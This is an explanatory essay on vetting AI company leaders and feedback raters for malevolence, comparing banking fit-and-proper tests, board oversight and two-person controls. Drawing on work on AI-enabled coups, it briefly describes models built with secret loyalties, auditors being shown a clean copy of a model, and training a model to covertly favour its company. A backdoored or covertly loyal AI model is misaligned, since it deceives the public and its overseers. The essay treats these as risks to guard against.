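A spy and a malevolent founder call for different checks. A spy may have a false name, unexplained income or a handler abroad, which investigators can look for. A founder who wants to dominate others may use their real name and have no debts. They may also care deeply about protecting the company's secrets, because strict security stops rivals from getting the same technology.

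Vetting meant to catch spies could still catch some malevolent people. At levels 4 and 5 of the SL5 draft, interviewers ask about character and reliability, and a referee might mention threats or cruelty. The federal security guidance that the draft builds on also notes that conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. But an interviewer with 30 minutes and a list of questions about foreign travel may never ask how someone treats subordinates.

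The schemes also base vetting on access to systems, but the people with the most power may need little access. For example, a chief executive who wants a model to secretly favour the company's interests can order an engineer to train it that way, without accessing the weights. The engineer would need level 5 vetting, but the chief executive might not. A director or large shareholder could have even less access and still decide who runs the company. Companies could close this gap by basing vetting levels on authority as well as access, so that anyone who can direct a weight custodian gets at least the same checks as the custodian.

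### Proposals aimed at malevolence

Jamie Harris's 2024 proposal for hard-to-fake tests covers staff at AI companies as well as political candidates and civil servants. He would start with small AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, because mistakes there would do less harm. Frontier developers would adopt the tests later.

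Harris says an organisation could test people before hiring them, before promoting them, or during performance reviews. He is most hopeful about hiring, because employers already expect to check applicants and find it easier to reject a stranger than to dismiss a colleague. But tests at hiring would miss the founders of AI companies, who never applied for their jobs. Testing before promotion would reach more of the people who matter, and a board could also test founders before giving them new powers, such as control over a much larger computing budget.

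The result could be binding, with automatic rejection above a set score, or advisory, as one piece of information for the decision-maker. Harris expects advisory tests to come first and sees them as a step towards binding ones. An advisory result fits the evidence better, because when malevolence is rare, most of the people flagged by even a very good test will not be malevolent. But a board that admires a candidate can explain away a bad result. As a compromise, a high score could always lead to interviews with former colleagues but never to rejection on its own.

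Harris thinks noisy screening is probably better than none, but this is true only if the company keeps its other safeguards. He would also like recruitment firms to sell such tests, which would spread them to ordinary jobs, where the case for screening is much weaker.

Althaus and Baumann's 2020 essay also proposes vetting the people whose feedback shapes an AI system. Developers often train a model by asking people which of two answers is better and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If malevolent people gave this feedback, the model might learn to be manipulative or cruel.

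One person's influence over a model depends on how the company gathers judgments of the model's answers. If 500 raters contribute equally, a cruel one supplies 0.2% of the feedback, and the company can compare that rater's choices with everyone else's. Whoever writes the raters' instructions has far more influence, since all 500 follow them. Developers also use AI models to judge answers against written principles, which gives the few people who write those principles even more influence. Having several people review every change to the instructions would therefore probably achieve more than screening thousands of raters.

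### Who could screen a chief executive

A board of directors is the obvious body to screen a chief executive, because it normally appoints one. It can hire an outside investigator to interview former staff and business partners, and make the appointment depend on the findings. But founders often choose the first directors or control enough votes to replace them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes, so the board cannot remove him against his will. In 2023, Anthropic announced that a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company would eventually elect a majority of its directors. Such a trust could insist on screening if its members were independent and careful.

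Investors can demand background checks before they invest. They have more influence over a young company that needs cash than over a famous one that can choose among investors. They may also tolerate a ruthless founder who makes them rich. US securities rules require companies that sell shares to the public to disclose certain events from the past ten years involving their directors and top executives, such as criminal convictions and bankruptcies. These rules protect shareholders from fraud, and the disclosures would not normally include years of cruelty to staff.

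The US government can require vetting as a customer. Before a US company can work on classified contracts, its top executive, its board chair and the officials responsible for security and insider threats must normally hold clearances. Other directors and executives do not need clearances if the board formally excludes them from classified information, and a parent company can leave the classified work to a subsidiary. The government could require wider vetting in its AI contracts, and under NSPM-11, agencies must already end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. However, the government's own interests as a customer could bias the vetting. The memorandum is also meant to ensure that no company can switch off an AI system that the military depends on, so officials might consider an executive "unreliable" for objecting to a military use.

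A licensing regulator could make approval of a company's leaders a condition for training or releasing very powerful models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's unpublished framework for frontier models as a licensing system in practice, though it licenses models, not people. A regulator that judged people would need more independence than current arrangements seem to provide. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the federal centre for AI safety, officially an independent part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the same staff judged the character of chief executives, a president could press them to fail a critic.

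*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI in public view. Public criteria and court appeals would also make it harder to misuse vetting for political ends.

### The model of "fit and proper" tests in banking

Bank regulators already judge the character of powerful private executives. In Britain, nobody may take a senior management post at a bank until the regulators accept that they are "fit and proper". The test covers honesty, integrity and reputation, competence, and financial soundness. It works in several steps:

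1. The bank investigates the candidate. It checks criminal records and asks employers from the past six years for references in a standard form, which must mention disciplinary findings.
2. The bank sends the regulators an application and a statement of what the candidate will be responsible for.
3. The regulators examine the record and may interview the candidate. They can approve the appointment, attach conditions or refuse.
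4. A candidate who faces refusal can reply and then take the case to an independent tribunal.
5. After the appointment, the bank must reassess the person every year, and the regulators can ban someone who turns out to be unfit.

The system also covers owners. Anyone who wants to acquire 10% or more of a British bank needs approval from regulators, who consider the buyer's reputation. A similar rule for AI companies would apply to the large shareholders whom access-based vetting misses.

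Regulators rarely refuse individuals formally, partly because banks usually withdraw a candidate once the regulators express doubts. Figures for whole firms give some idea of how often these quiet withdrawals happen. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two British regulators, reported that about one in five firms seeking authorisation in 2021–22 withdrew or failed to get it, up from one in 14 the year before. These figures don't measure how many dangerous people the test stopped, because some of the firms may just have filled in the forms badly.

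Unsuitable people can also pass the test. British regulators approved Paul Flowers as chair of the Co-operative Bank in 2010, although he had little banking experience. The bank nearly collapsed in 2013, and in 2018 the FCA banned him from the industry over his personal conduct while he was chair.

Even so, the banking model suits AI companies better than a personality test does. It relies mainly on what people have done, which is harder to fake than questionnaire answers and raises fewer problems under disability law. It can also cover how they treat others. The FCA's conduct rules already covered serious bullying, harassment and violence at banks, and since September 2026 they have done so at tens of thousands of other firms. A licensing law for AI could cover the same conduct and require former employers to report it.

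Founders who already run their companies would be the hardest cases. When Britain introduced its current system in 2016, most senior bankers already approved under the old rules kept their approval without a new assessment. An AI law that did the same for founders who had never been assessed would exempt the most powerful people in the industry. If the law instead made founders apply, a refusal could wreck a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the regulator would be under heavy pressure to approve them.

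### What happened when OpenAI's board acted

A board may find it hard to remove a chief executive even when it has the legal power. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The board said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days, the company announced that Altman would return and that most of the directors who had dismissed him would leave.

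The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The new board expressed full confidence in him and restored him as a director. Altman apologised for how he had handled a dispute with a former director.

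Nobody in this process assessed Altman's personality, and none of the findings concerns malevolence. The episode is relevant because the directors had clear authority to dismiss a chief executive with no controlling stake, but could not make the dismissal last. Staff could leave together, and a wealthy partner was ready to employ them. A board that tried to dismiss a popular founder over a failed test would face the same pressure with weaker evidence.

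The employees' revolt can also count as a safeguard. If a board dismissed a good leader for bad reasons, staff might be the only people able to stop it. A board that wanted its decision to last would need to agree on a procedure beforehand, investigate fully, hear the chief executive's side and be ready to explain its reasons to the staff.

### Limiting power instead of judging character

Many people who worry about the misuse of AI would arrange each company so that no one person could do catastrophic harm, instead of screening anyone for malevolence. This approach does not require a valid test, which nobody has. It also protects against kind people who make terrible mistakes, employees blackmailed by a foreign state, and leaders who become cruel only after years in power. It does not label harmless people as dangerous or create files of intimate information. Outsiders can also verify it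 more easily, because an auditor can check whether copying a model's weights requires two people's approval but cannot check whether a chief executive is sincere.

Some of these limits already exist. When Anthropic strengthened its security in 2025, it announced that two people would have to authorise access to model weights. The SL5 draft would also physically restrict how fast data can leave the most secure computers, so that a thief could not quickly send out the weights even if every other defence failed.

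Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain why such limits may become more important. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or expose the plan. Advanced AI could do their work. Suppose each participant has a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others. If a plot needs 1,000 people, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If AI reduces the number to 10, the chance rises to about 90%. In reality, people influence one another's choices, so the exact figures would differ, but a plot that needs fewer people is still less likely to meet a refusal.

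The paper identifies three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would serve the public normally while working for that person. A small group could keep the most powerful capabilities to itself. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules that forbid AI systems to help with coups, independent checks for secret loyalties, strong security inside the company, and wider sharing of powerful capabilities among groups that can restrain one another.

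None of these measures involves assessing whether the chief executive is a psychopath, but people must still write the rules, choose the auditors and decide what the model refuses to do. A malevolent chief executive could appoint a loyal head of security or give auditors a clean copy of the model while using a different one. Two-person approval also fails if one of the two depends on the other for promotion. As AI takes over more of a company's work, fewer employees will be able to notice such abuses. Requiring several approvals can also delay an urgent safety fix as easily as a dangerous order, and companies racing to release models will be tempted to simplify the process.

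The disagreement is partly about whether anyone can constrain the leader of an AI developer. As with heads of state, a leader's character matters most when they can remove or outlast every check on their power, but such a leader can also refuse to be screened.

A company could use the second approach to decide where it needs the first. It would list everyone who could switch off a safeguard alone or appoint someone who could. For each person listed, it would try to add a second approver with a different boss. It would then prioritize interviewing former colleagues of the new approvers and of anyone still on the list.
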